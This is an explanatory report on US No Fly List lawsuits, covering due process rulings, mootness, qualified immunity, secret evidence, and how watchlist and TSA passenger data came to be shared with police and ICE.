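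**The private interest.** Government lawyers argued that nobody has a constitutional right to travel by plane in particular. In August 2013, Judge Brown (2013) rejected this argument for international travel in *Latif v. Holder*. People can drive between states, but Salah Ali Ahmed, the Georgia electrical technician, could not drive to Yemen when his brother died in 2012. Brown compared the ban to an earlier case in which officials kept a woman's passport. That woman had not lost every means of going abroad either, but she could do so "only with great difficulty, if at all".

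Sea travel was not a reliable alternative to flying. Abdullatif Muthanna planned a 36-day journey by land and sea from New York State to Yemen, but a ship's captain refused to take him on the recommendation of US border officials. Brown also found that the plaintiffs had a protected interest in their reputations, because the ban marked them as suspected terrorists. She later gave this interest less weight because usually only people near the ticket counter would learn of the ban.

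**The risk of error.** Brown asked both sides for more information before deciding the rest, and ruled on 24 June 2014. The government argued that mistakes were unlikely because it updated the watchlist daily and audited it regularly. Brown accepted that its controls had improved. But she pointed to Rahinah Ibrahim, who was listed because of a mistake on a form, and nobody discovered the mistake until 2013.

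She objected mainly to the combination of a low standard and a one-sided record. Officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone, and the person never learned what they suspected, so he could not correct a simple factual error. Appealing to a court did not solve this, because the judges read the same file as the officials and asked only whether it supported a reasonable suspicion.

An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose officials have 100 files, each recording only that a man travelled to a region where militants train. Twenty of the men went to train and 80 went for innocent reasons, so judging from his file alone, each man has a one-in-five chance of having gone to train. If that is enough for reasonable suspicion, officials list all 100 men.

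Now suppose officials tell each man what worries them, and 60 of the 80 innocent men can document why they went. Removing those 60 leaves 20 innocent men on the list, along with all 20 trainees. Raising the standard of proof while keeping the reasons secret would work much worse here. If officials needed a better-than-even chance that a man is a trainee, they would have to remove all 100 men, including the trainees.

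Judge Brown found that the interests in preventing terrorism and protecting classified information weighed heavily in the government's favour. She said that she could not and would not order officials to give the plaintiffs classified information. But the notice the plaintiffs wanted would come only after an airline had turned them away, so it would not alert suspects who had never been stopped.

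Rulings in other cases suggested that the government could give some explanation without endangering security. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit considered the case of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over suspected links to terrorism. The court suggested giving such a group an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The thirteen travellers had received no reasons, while in a similar Ohio case a judge found the notice inadequate even though the government had told the charity it was investigating links to Hamas.

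### What she ordered

Brown ruled that the procedure violated due process. The government had to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the No Fly List and give reasons specific enough for them to respond with relevant evidence. It also had to include their responses in the record that officials and judges would review. The government could withhold some or all of the reasons if disclosing them created an undue risk to national security, but it had to decide this case by case, and its decisions had to be open to court review.

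She also found a violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress had told the government to give passengers a way to correct wrong information, but DHS TRIP did not let them find out what the information was.

The judge left the design of the new procedure to the government. She did not order it to remove anyone from the list, hold a hearing or use a higher standard of proof. The government appealed but soon withdrew the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

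### Seven plaintiffs could fly, and six could not

On 10 October 2014 the government disclosed that seven of the thirteen plaintiffs, including Latif and Ahmed, were not on the No Fly List. Ahmed had waited more than four years for an answer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the government had removed all seven, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2016) records only that they were "not then on" the list. FBI agents had told some of the seven that they were listed, so removal is the most likely explanation in at least those cases.

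The other six were still on the list. In late November the government sent each of them a letter with the criterion he supposedly met and some of the reasons, and gave them until 15 December to respond. Their lawyers asked for more information, but the government refused. All six disputed their listings. By the end of January 2015, TSA's acting Administrator had decided to keep all of them on the list.

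In March 2016, Brown found that the new procedure satisfied most of her requirements "in principle". She held that reasonable suspicion was an acceptable standard as long as the government gave each man enough information to respond meaningfully. She also ruled that due process did not require a live hearing.

But Judge Brown could not tell whether each man had received enough information, because the government had not identified what it was withholding. It gave her a classified explanation, which the plaintiffs could not see. In October 2016, she ruled for the government on the remaining procedural claims (Brown, 2016, *Order on Remaining Motions for Partial SJ*).

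One of the six had died, and another withdrew during the appeal. The remaining four were Faisal Kashem, Raymond Knaeble, Amir Meshal and Persaud. The case became *Kashem v. Barr* after the lead plaintiff and the Attorney General changed.

### Were the criteria too vague?

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in *Kashem v. Barr* on 21 October 2019. Judge Raymond Fisher, writing for a three-judge panel, first considered whether the No Fly criteria were unconstitutionally vague. A rule is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it covers, or if officials have so little guidance that they can apply it arbitrarily.

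The plaintiffs argued that the criteria refer to a "threat" of terrorism without explaining which trips, friendships or online posts might make someone a threat. Officials can also rely on legal conduct. Two experts for the plaintiffs, a sociologist and a forensic psychiatrist, said they knew of no method that reliably predicts who will commit terrorism.

Fisher replied that the Supreme Court had already allowed predictions of dangerousness in cases about detaining juveniles before trial and sentencing murderers to death. The plaintiffs pointed out that the people in those cases had hearings, lawyers and access to the evidence. Fisher answered that this argument was more about fair procedure than vagueness.

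He called the lack of detail about conduct "a valid concern", but decided only whether these four men could have known that what they allegedly did would raise suspicion. According to the government, two of them had received weapons training from armed groups in Somalia, and a third had distributed a terrorist's lectures and said he was willing to fight US forces in Iraq. The judges thought it reasonably clear that such conduct would meet the criteria. The men vigorously dispute these allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

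The government told the fourth man only that it had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen. The judges relied on classified filings to conclude that someone in his position had fair notice that his conduct met the criteria, so neither he nor the public can check whether the conclusion was right.

The government had not published the criteria when the men allegedly did these things. Fisher held that the men were entitled to fair notice of the policy, not of its wording, and had not shown they lacked it. Papers, Please! (2019) disagreed and added that the ban might be an unconstitutional retroactive punishment. That argument was probably weak, because courts generally apply the rule against retroactive punishment to criminal penalties, and the government treats the No Fly List as a civil measure.

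The court ruled narrowly on vagueness. The criteria clearly covered the four men's alleged conduct, so the judges would not consider whether the criteria were too vague for other people. Someone listed for much more ordinary behaviour could still bring that challenge.

### Suspicion, secrets and hearings

The plaintiffs wanted the government to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", the standard for deporting someone or committing them to a psychiatric hospital. They argued that under reasonable suspicion, officials could ban someone from flying even if they thought that person was probably harmless. Fisher acknowledged that the government had found no case in which reasonable suspicion justified such a serious loss of liberty.

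He upheld the standard anyway. Congress had told TSA to identify passengers who "may be" a threat and keep them off planes, and he considered this a reasonable decision about who should bear the risk of mistakes. This is one of the less convincing parts of the opinion, because due process limits what Congress can authorise, so an instruction from Congress can't justify the standard by itself. But the other cases don't clearly favour the plaintiffs, since those requiring stronger evidence involved greater losses of liberty than a ban on flying.

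On secrecy, the plaintiffs won a better rule than they had before. The government may withhold a reason for a listing only if two conditions hold:

1. The reason is classified and truly affects national security.
2. The government has no reasonable way to reduce the unfairness without endangering national security, such as giving the traveller an unclassified summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

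The same conditions apply to classified evidence. The government must generally hand over the unclassified evidence itself, not just a summary. If it withholds anything on security grounds, it should tell the court what it withheld, why, and why a less drastic step would not work. The court should examine those claims critically.

The new rule did not help the four men. The government had given them no original evidence, not even the unclassified part. Brown had accepted summaries instead because separating classified from unclassified material could be very difficult. Fisher said that courts should not generally presume such difficulty, but that any error was harmless. After reading the secret files, the judges were not persuaded that the missing evidence would have let the men undermine their listings.

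That reasoning partly brings back the problem Brown identified in 2014, because the judges had to guess how the men would have answered evidence withheld from them. In the government's favour, three of the men received summaries detailed enough to answer, and none of the four submitted any evidence with his response. But they had only about three weeks to reply, and it is hard to choose useful evidence without knowing exactly what it has to disprove.

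The plaintiffs also wanted to question witnesses at a live hearing. One said he had been coerced into making incriminating statements while detained in Kenya and Ethiopia. The plaintiffs noted that the Constitution requires a hearing before the government cuts off someone's welfare payments, which they considered a smaller loss of liberty. Fisher agreed that these listings depended partly on disputed facts, hearsay and whom officials believed, but he held that questioning witnesses could accidentally expose foreign sources or intelligence methods, and that written responses were enough here.

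### Which court reviews TSA's order?

The new procedure gave the final decision to TSA's Administrator, which weakened the 2012 reasoning that had allowed the plaintiffs' case into district court. The U.S. government's *Defendants Supplemental Memo in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2016) argued that the statute about TSA's orders applied because TSA now made the decision. The ACLU (2017) replied that the Screening Center still determined who was placed on the list.

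The government won this argument before Brown in 2017 and again on appeal. A traveller who claims he doesn't belong on the list must now go straight to an appeals court, ordinarily within 60 days of TSA's order. Both sides appeared to agree that a challenge to the fairness of the procedure can still begin in a district court.

The change disadvantages travellers because a district judge can hear witnesses and order the government to produce documents, as happened in Ibrahim's case, whereas an appeals court usually works from the agency's record. Fisher recognised this but said the statute required the change. He noted that under the reformed process the record includes the traveller's response and the unclassified reasons, and that an appeals court can send a case back for more fact-finding.

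### Did the plaintiffs get enough?

The table compares what the plaintiffs asked for with the Ninth Circuit's general rules and what the last four men actually received.

| Request | General rule after 2019 | What the four men received |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | Reasonable suspicion is enough | No higher standard |
| All the reasons | Required, with an exception for secrets | Some reasons, and only one sentence for one man |
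| The evidence itself, for and against them | Unclassified evidence generally required; exception for secrets | Summaries for three men and none for the fourth |
| A live hearing with cross-examination | Possibly required in some cases | Written responses only |
| Access to secret evidence for a cleared lawyer | Allowed where appropriate | No access |

The plaintiffs' most important gain is probably that Americans kept off a flight by the No Fly List can now get confirmation that they are on it. Seven of the thirteen plaintiffs also learned through the case that they could fly. The Congressional Research Service reports that several courts found the old procedure unconstitutional, but Brown's ruling was the one that prompted the change.

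The ACLU (2019) said the appeals court had let the government "hide behind overblown secrecy claims". It pointed out that the four men had been unable to fly for more than nine years and that nobody had ever charged them with a crime. The government may have evidence that it can't use in a public trial, so the lack of charges doesn't prove that the men are harmless. But without charges, they never had the chance to contest any such evidence at trial.

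The government's best argument is that written reasons can correct many mistakes at much less risk than a hearing. Even the single sentence about Yemen would help a man who could document an innocent reason for going. It would help much less if officials were really worried about someone he met on the trip, because he could explain why he went without addressing the reason for his listing.

A live hearing would be most useful when the case depends on whether a particular witness is telling the truth, but those cases could also pose the greatest risk to secret sources. The government has a much weaker argument for withholding unclassified evidence, since convenience is a poor reason to do so. The court largely recognised this in its 2019 ruling, which may help future applicants more than it helped the four men.

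How much travellers benefit may depend on where they live, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind only federal courts in the western states. In Virginia, the judge in *Mohamed v. Holder et al* declined to assess the new procedure until the plaintiff had gone through it. The judge planned to consider how much factual detail the plaintiff received and whether it gave him a reasonable opportunity to rebut the allegations. The procedure could therefore fail this test for a traveller who gets a vaguer letter, even if it passes for others.

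The Ninth Circuit also left open whether the Constitution might sometimes require a less severe restriction than a complete ban on flying. The four men did not ask the Supreme Court to hear their case. It closed in December 2019, after nine and a half years, without any court having decided whether they belonged on the list.

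## Why do so few listed people get a final ruling?

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit ended with a judge ordering the government to correct its records. Few other listed people have got that far. The four men in *Kashem v. Barr* got a final ruling on the redress procedure, but not on whether they belonged on the No Fly List. Other lawsuits have ended, or gone on for more than ten years, without settling either question. The legal rules that prevent final rulings mostly have sensible purposes, and many apply far beyond watchlists.

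### Removal before judgment

The Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) summarises the allegations of Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who came from Sudan, which no court has tested. He says that in 2009 he travelled from Portland, Oregon, to Sudan on business, and two FBI agents at the US embassy told him he was on the No Fly List and could not fly home. They questioned him about his mosque in Portland and offered to help get him off the list if he informed on other worshippers. He refused and went to the United Arab Emirates, where he says the authorities tortured him and, at the FBI's request, detained him for 106 days. The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that he ended up in Sweden, which refused him asylum and, by his account, flew him back to Portland on a private jet.

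Fikre sued in May 2013, while he was still in Sweden. In 2015 the government reconsidered his listing under its new redress procedure and kept him on the list. In May 2016 it removed him and asked the court to dismiss the case. His law firm, Jenner & Block, says the government did not explain the removal.

The government relied on mootness, the rule that a court dismisses a case when no live dispute remains. The rule saves courts and parties the time and money of arguing about a problem that has been fixed. But a defendant who stops the challenged conduct only after being sued has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to recur. Otherwise the defendant could stop, get the case dismissed and start again.

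A district judge dismissed Fikre's case, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2018. The government then filed a declaration that it would not put him back on the list "based on the currently available information". A second judge dismissed his claims, and the Ninth Circuit revived them in 2022. At the Supreme Court, government lawyer Sopan Joshi argued that the declaration made clear that officials would not relist Fikre for their original reasons.

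All nine justices rejected the government's position in March 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the government had a "formidable burden" to meet and that its promise covered only what Fikre had already done (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*). If officials had listed him partly for attending a particular mosque, the promise would stop them from relisting him for praying there in 2009, but a future visit would be new information that the promise did not cover. The government replied that Fikre had presumably mixed freely with other Muslims since 2016 without being relisted. The Supreme Court held that this speculation could not replace a commitment from the government about how it would act.

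To end such a case, the government has to prove what it will do in future, but it doesn't have to admit that the listing was wrong. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, agreed with the result but added that he did not read the decision as requiring the government to disclose classified information "as a matter of course" (quoted in Papers, Please!, *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward*). However, it is hard to promise not to relist someone for the same conduct without revealing what the conduct was. The government might avoid this problem by promising notice and a hearing before any new listing, but Jenner & Block pointed out that the declaration offered neither.

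The Supreme Court called its judgment provisional because new facts might show that the case was moot. In Oregon, Fikre filed his eighth amended complaint in January 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Judge Michael Mosman rejected the government's renewed argument that the case was moot that June and let Fikre pursue his due process claims about his own listing. But he dismissed Fikre's challenge to the No Fly List as a whole, noting that most people on it are foreigners with no constitutional right to enter the United States or travel within it. The case was still listed as ongoing in 2026, thirteen years after Fikre filed it.

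Papers, Please! accuses the government of removing people who sue from the list so that it never has to defend its decisions. Several plaintiffs have come off the list during their lawsuits. The government may have removed them for that reason, or the lawsuits may have led agencies to review the files and find that some listings weren't justified. Either way, the person can fly again, but the public doesn't learn whether the listing was lawful.

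### Damages and immunity

A claim for money can continue after a traveller is removed from the list, because being allowed to fly again doesn't pay for earlier tickets the traveller couldn't use. Muhammad Tanvir, Jameel Algibhah and Naveed Shinwari, three Muslim men living in the United States, made such a claim against individual FBI agents, alleging that the agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List because they refused to inform on Muslim communities. Algibhah said agents asked him to infiltrate a mosque in Queens and to "act like an extremist" in online forums (*Tanvir v. Tanzin*, Second Circuit, 2024).

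They sued in October 2013. In June 2015 the Department of Homeland Security told them it knew of no reason they should be unable to fly. They no longer needed a court order to get off the list, so they agreed to drop that part of the case.

They still wanted damages under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening someone's religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. The trial judge ruled that the act did not allow damages against individual officials. The Second Circuit disagreed, and in December 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the three men in *Tanzin v. Tanvir*. The Court gave their wasted plane tickets as an example of a loss that only damages can remedy.

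The agents then claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless any reasonable official would have known that the conduct was illegal. The rationale is that an agent who breaks the law without clear warning shouldn't have to pay out of his own pocket. Courts also try to decide immunity early, to spare officials a long lawsuit.

The trial judge accepted this defence in 2023, and the Second Circuit agreed in October 2024. None of the men had told the agents that his objection to informing was religious. Tanvir and Shinwari had said informing was too dangerous, and Algibhah had said he would do it once the agents took him off the list. The judges concluded that the agents had no reason to know they were pressing the men to act against their religious beliefs.

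This is a reasonable reading of a law that protects religious practice, but it is hard on someone in Tanvir's position. A man who thinks an FBI agent controls whether he can visit his family has good reason to give the least provocative excuse. Fear for his own safety is also a good reason to refuse, but the act doesn't protect it.

The Second Circuit set a clear rule for future cases that officials may not list someone for refusing on religious grounds to inform, and then make his removal depend on violating his beliefs. An agent who does this now will find it harder to claim that the law was unclear, at least in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the court's rulings bind federal judges. In a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights (2024), which represented him, Tanvir said that the men had "won back our ability to fly". But the courts decided on immunity by assuming that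 the allegations were true, so nobody ever established what the agents had done.

### No protected interest

Listed people who can still fly must first show that repeated searches take away their liberty. If a court decides that they don't, due process does not apply, and the court never has to decide whether the procedures are fair.

The Fourth Circuit's *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021) describes the allegations of Elhady and 22 other people, who sued because they believed they were on the watchlist, though not on the No Fly List. Elhady said that border officers handcuffed him and held him in a freezing room without shoes or a jacket until he passed out. Another plaintiff said that extra screening made him miss his brother's funeral in Libya. Most airport delays lasted an hour or less, and border delays typically lasted a couple of hours.

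The plaintiffs claimed that the watchlist interfered with their travel within the country and abroad, and falsely marked them as terrorists, according to the Eastern District of Virginia (2019). Judge Anthony Trenga ruled in their favour that September, finding the redress procedure inadequate because travellers could not learn whether they were listed or see the evidence against them. He ordered the government to review their cases under better procedures, but it appealed before he had settled the full remedy.

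The Fourth Circuit reversed his ruling in March 2021. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson held that there is no constitutional right to convenient travel. None of the plaintiffs had said that the watchlist kept them from reaching a destination, and many passengers who aren't listed go through the same searches. The government has even more power at the border, where the Supreme Court had upheld a sixteen-hour detention.

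The plaintiffs' claim about their reputations depended on a test that lawyers call "stigma-plus". A plaintiff has to show three things:

1. The government made a statement that damages his good name.
2. It made the statement public.
3. It also changed or took away one of his legal rights.

The third requirement, the "plus", comes from *Paul v. Davis*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Officials had sent more than 800 businesses a list of shoplifters that wrongly included a man named Davis. The Court held that the damage to his reputation was not enough by itself. If a government agency calls an employee a thief and fires him for it, he may meet the test because he has also lost his job.

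Being labelled a suspected terrorist is a stigma, but Wilkinson held that the plaintiffs failed the other two requirements. The government shares the watchlist with other agencies, local police and some companies in sensitive industries, but does not publish it. Delays and searches did not count as the "plus", because the plaintiffs had no right to travel without them. The plaintiffs also argued that being listed could make people lose jobs, licences and guns, but they had not shown that any of them had lost one for that reason. One man who had lost his job admitted that he and his manager "didn't get along".

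The government has good reasons to want a demanding test. Officials write unfavourable things about people all the time, and agencies could hardly function if every critical memo led to a constitutional lawsuit. The government also argued that a terrorist group that found out which of its members were not on the watchlist could send those members through an airport. But the test is difficult for a listed person to meet, because he has to show that he lost a job or a licence because of the watchlist, while the government won't confirm that he is on it and an employer may not say why it turned him down.

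*Elhady Reversed*, an essay in the George Washington University's law review, argues that courts defer too readily to national security claims and so give too little weight to the harm plaintiffs suffer. That criticism is more convincing for people treated as Elhady was than for those who lost half an hour at an airport. Wilkinson suggested that people could challenge extreme treatment as an unreasonable search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment. Elhady might get a remedy for the freezing room that way, but he would probably stay on the watchlist.

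Because the Fourth Circuit found no protected interest, it did not have to decide whether the redress procedure was adequate, though it doubted that the plaintiffs would have won on that question. It also noted that the Screening Center receives about 113,000 nominations a year and accepts around 99%. The high acceptance rate may mean that agencies send in well-prepared cases, or that the Center is a weak check on the agencies. If the court had ruled on the fairness of the procedures, it might have examined which explanation was right.

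Someone on the No Fly List has a better chance of meeting the stigma-plus test, because the ban restricts what they may do. In *Yonas Fikre v. FBI* (2022), the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider Fikre's stigma-plus claim and to take into account his time on the No Fly List.

Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran who drives a truck in Oklahoma, kept his watchlist case going in another way. He came off the No Fly List in 2020, but TSA still had not granted him two credentials he wanted for work, one for entering secure areas of ports and similar facilities and one for carrying hazardous materials. In May 2025 TSA preliminarily refused both, saying that he might pose a security threat. That August, a Fourth Circuit panel ruled that being without the credentials was a concrete harm and that his watchlist status had plausibly caused it (Rushing and Gregory, 2025, *Long v. Bondi*). Long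 could therefore challenge his place on the watchlist, but the trial judge still had to decide whether he had a valid legal claim.

Long also said Oklahoma City police had stopped him five times in about three months because of the watchlist. The majority held that these stops did not entitle him to sue, because the police had later agreed not to stop anyone solely for being listed. Judge Roger Gregory dissented on this point. Long had said the stops continued, and Gregory thought sharing a terrorist label with local police was itself a harm.

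### Secret evidence

A listed person whose case reaches a judge may never see the evidence. Fahmi Ahmed Moharam, a US and Yemeni citizen refused boarding in 2017, learned through the redress process that he was on the No Fly List. When he asked why, the government gave him a "sparse statement", as Wilkins (2025) described it in the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

The government will show some classified evidence to judges in private. But in a February 2024 letter about Fikre's case, Prelogar (2024), then the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, wrote that in No Fly cases the government does not share such evidence even with opposing lawyers who have security clearances, because wider disclosure creates additional risks to national security. The *Kashem* ruling had named sharing evidence with cleared lawyers as one way to make the use of secret evidence fairer, but that safeguard is of little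 use if the government never agrees to it and judges don't require it.

The state secrets privilege is more drastic because it lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether if disclosure would endanger national security. A judge may dismiss a case that can't safely go ahead without that evidence. The privilege protects informants and investigative methods that an open trial might expose, but it can leave someone with no remedy even if the government broke the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government claimed the privilege in Ibrahim's case over the secret exception it had used to put her back on the watchlist and its reasons for doing so.

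Nobody has yet settled how the privilege will affect Fikre's lawsuit, but a surveillance case gives some idea of how long such disputes can last. Muslims in Southern California sued the FBI for allegedly spying on them, and the government said that going ahead would expose counter-intelligence information. SCOTUSblog reports that a trial judge dismissed the claims, an appeals court reinstated them, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2022. *Justices Remand State Secrets Dispute In FBI Spying Case* (Grande, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court again in April 2026.

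### Which court, and which decision?

Challenges to TSA's orders go by statute straight to the appeals courts. This prevents two courts from ruling on the same order at once and avoids a trial over a decision the agency has already made on a written record. But the statute does not cover the Screening Center's original decision to list someone, so whether a traveller's case survives may depend on which decision he challenges.

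Moharam challenged TSA's decision in the D.C. Circuit. The Screening Center then removed him from the list, and the court dismissed his case as moot in April 2025, a year after Fikre had won on the question of mootness. Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025) reports that Judge Wilkins found Moharam's claims could not recur because the government had said it would not put him back on the list.

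Long had received much the same promise as Fikre, and the Fourth Circuit let his No Fly claims go ahead four months later. Rushing and Gregory explain that Moharam had asked the court only to overturn TSA's order, which his removal had already replaced, while Long claimed that the Screening Center had listed him for unconstitutional reasons and wanted a court order to protect him in future.

| | Challenge to TSA's order | Challenge to the original listing |
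|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Appeals court | District court |
| What the judges examine | Whether TSA was right to keep him on the list | Why and how the Screening Center listed him |
| What removal did | Ended Moharam's case | Did not end Fikre's or Long's |

A traveller who completes the government's redress process may therefore be less likely to get a ruling than one who sues over the original listing. Moharam got off the list, which was the main thing he wanted, but he got no judgment on whether he should have been on it. His ban had begun in 2017 or earlier.

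Saad Bin Khalid ran into a different problem with the same statute. An airline refused to let him board a flight from Pakistan to the United States, and he learned through the redress process that he was on the No Fly List. Since everyone on that list is also on the wider watchlist, he tried to challenge both listings in one lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explained in April that someone who has gone through redress must challenge his No Fly listing separately, in an appeals court. He therefore needed two cases to contest what may be largely the same suspicion. Khalid was still on the No Fly List when Pillard (2026), writing for the court in the No Fly case, noted that TSA's Administrator had considered nonpublic recommendations from the Screening Center.

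Even judges can find the statute hard to apply. Long sued in Virginia in 2015. In 2020 the trial judge there transferred some of his claims to the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia. Two years later that court pointed out that, because Long lived in Oklahoma, only the D.C. Circuit or the Tenth Circuit could decide claims against a TSA order. By then he was off the No Fly List, so the Fourth Circuit declared those claims moot, but it had to abandon that conclusion after Fikre's victory. In August 2025, nearly ten years after he sued, it sent Long back to the trial court in Virginia.

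## What else did the list and its data come to be used for?

Saadiq Long, the Oklahoma truck driver, said that city police kept stopping his car because of the watchlist. Such stops were possible because the government shares the list far beyond airports. More recently, the government has also begun comparing air passengers' details with records unrelated to terrorism.

### Who receives the list

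*Mislabeled as a Threat*, a December 2023 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lists the main federal users of watchlist data. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses it at the border, the State Department for passports and visas, and the Defense Department to decide who may enter military bases. The FBI puts a restricted version in the National Crime Information Center, a database that police search during traffic stops. Some agencies can also see those records when they vet job applicants.

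More than 500 private bodies, including the security forces of colleges, hospitals and prisons, have access to part of the list for law enforcement purposes. The government disclosed this in 2019, in the lawsuit brought by Anas Elhady and others. The trial judge also noted that the government shares watchlist data with more than 60 foreign governments.

A campus police officer has good reason to want to know if a driver he has stopped may be dangerous. But he doesn't see the evidence behind a listing, and he may treat a weak suspicion as a strong one. The Muslim civil rights group CAIR (2023) responded to the Senate report by asking the Biden administration to stop the FBI from sharing the list at all.

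The Screening Center's computer system also holds other lists. In 2015 the Attorney General let the Center add people involved in transnational organised crime, and in 2018 another order let it keep further sets of data. CBP screens travellers against the organised-crime list. TSA doesn't use that list at airports, but does use it to vet people who apply for security credentials.

### Twenty-two reasons for a search

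The Senate staff counted at least 22 reasons officials might search or question a traveller more closely. These included at least ten TSA lists and processes, at least ten from CBP, and at least two others. Some had to do with agriculture, immigration or health. When TSA decides in advance to search someone, it has usually picked them at random.

A traveller can therefore correct one problem and still be stopped for another. If DHS TRIP clears a woman of a false watchlist match and a border officer searches her a month later under an unrelated rule, she will probably conclude that the redress process failed. The staff accepted that overlapping checks can improve security, but neither TSA nor CBP collected the data needed to see whether the same people or groups were being searched repeatedly.

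### Quiet Skies

Quiet Skies, a TSA program dating from about 2010, selected passengers by rules instead of by name. TSA wrote the rules using intelligence about how terrorists travel, and CBP's computers applied them to travel records. The rules were secret, but one might have picked out anyone who had recently spent a month near a conflict zone. Passengers who matched a rule got extra screening for a limited time, and from March 2018 air marshals might also watch them during the flight.

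The Boston Globe revealed Quiet Skies that July. Air marshals had been noting whether passengers slept, sweated or fidgeted. TSA then told congressional staff that marshals had watched about 5,000 people in recent months and that none had warranted further scrutiny. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA had not set up adequate measures of whether the program worked.

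Selecting people by rule avoids some of the problems with matching names, since nobody is stopped for having a name like a listed person's. However, it is harder to appeal. A traveller confused with a listed Alexey Volkov can show that he is someone else, but that doesn't help a traveller who was selected because of a trip he did take.

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. She said it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack, and she accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. Her examples included Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had become a Trump supporter. When Gabbard's case became public in 2024, TSA had said that matching one of its rules was not evidence against a person.

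That September, the Senate committee, by then chaired by the Republican Rand Paul, held a hearing on the program. Paul said TSA had also targeted people it suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. They included an air marshal's wife who, by his account, had gone to the rally that day but not into the Capitol. In the weeks after the attack, TSA's Administrator said publicly his staff were assessing hundreds of names with law enforcement agencies to find anyone who might threaten a flight. Checking those names before the presidential inauguration was reasonable, but a hurried check of that size could easily include people who had only attended a lawful rally.

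### Finding people to deport

Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used air passengers' details to find people to arrest. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, a chronology of news coverage, dates the practice to March of that year. TSA reportedly sent ICE a list of travellers several times a week. ICE could compare the list with its records of people under final deportation orders and send officers to the airport.

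The two agencies signed a formal agreement that May. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, sued to obtain it and published it in July 2026. The agreement provides for TSA to share passenger data and for ICE to store it, but the government blacked out most of the description of the data. According to a letter from House members Ramirez, Tlaib and colleagues, the data include names and birth dates.

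The agreement is hard to reconcile with what TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told a House committee in January 2026. "We don't send the information to ICE, we help ICE check against information," she said, according to WABE's *TSA shares passengers’ personal information with immigration enforcement, documents show*. The difference matters to travellers ICE isn't looking for. If TSA compares the names itself and reports only the matches, ICE learns nothing about anyone else, but if TSA sends its passenger lists, ICE can keep records of other people's trips. TSA's rule of deleting most records within seven days of a trip doesn't by itself erase ICE's copy.

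TSA gave ICE records on more than 31,000 travellers, and these tips led to more than 800 arrests by the end of February 2026, according to internal ICE data reported in Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from U.S. airport security* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 39 travellers. However, a former ICE official told The New York Times that three quarters of the flagged names in one region led to an arrest. The rates may differ because ICE discarded most of the records before flagging anyone, or because that region was unusual. Reuters could not tell how many of the arrests took place inside airports.

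ICE has also targeted people without deportation orders. *Federal immigration authorities targeting airports for arrests* (ABC News, July 2026) described an immigration memo about airport arrests of people who had overstayed their visas. Another document listed at least 27 such arrests, without saying over what period. An immigration lawyer said that some of those detained had valid work permits and no criminal record.

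The Department of Homeland Security says that people in the country illegally should fly only to leave it. McNeill told the House committee that TSA may share information with other parts of the department. The government's case is strongest for someone under a final deportation order, which is a better basis for an arrest than the reasonable suspicion behind a watchlist entry. It is weaker for someone whose application to stay is pending. Using the data for immigration arrests could harm aviation security, because it gives people who fear ICE a reason to book under false names.

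The agreement cites the 2008 Secure Flight rule as TSA's authority, but Reuters points out that the rule describes a counterterrorism program. American Oversight sued only for documents, so its lawsuit won't settle whether the rule allows the sharing.

Airlines' own records are a separate source of data. In August 2026 two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown, asked GAO to investigate the Department of Transportation over claims that federal agencies had obtained these records without warrants (Mion, 2026, *Lawmakers seek probe after airlines’ passenger records allegedly shared with federal agencies*). The airport arrests were continuing in late November, and state officials, immigration lawyers and airline workers objected after officers detained travellers at the gate (Tubman, 2026, *ICE airport arrests spark outrage during busy holiday travel week*).

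### People who watched immigration agents

Some Americans say they lost their trusted-traveller status because they had observed immigration agents at work. Three of them sued in California in July 2026, along with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. One of the three, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, followed a Border Patrol agent by car, at what she says was a safe distance, and lost her Global Entry status three days later, according to Kansas Press Association's *Lawsuit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026).

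Another plaintiff, a San Diego resident named Walker, said that agents boxed in her car in a supermarket car park and pointed a camera at her face and licence plate. The Los Angeles Times' *DHS surveilled peaceful protesters and then yanked their Global Entry* (2026) reports that she learned five days later that DHS had revoked her Global Entry. She said she had never shown the agents her driving licence. The plaintiffs allege that agents identify observers with facial recognition and licence plate readers.

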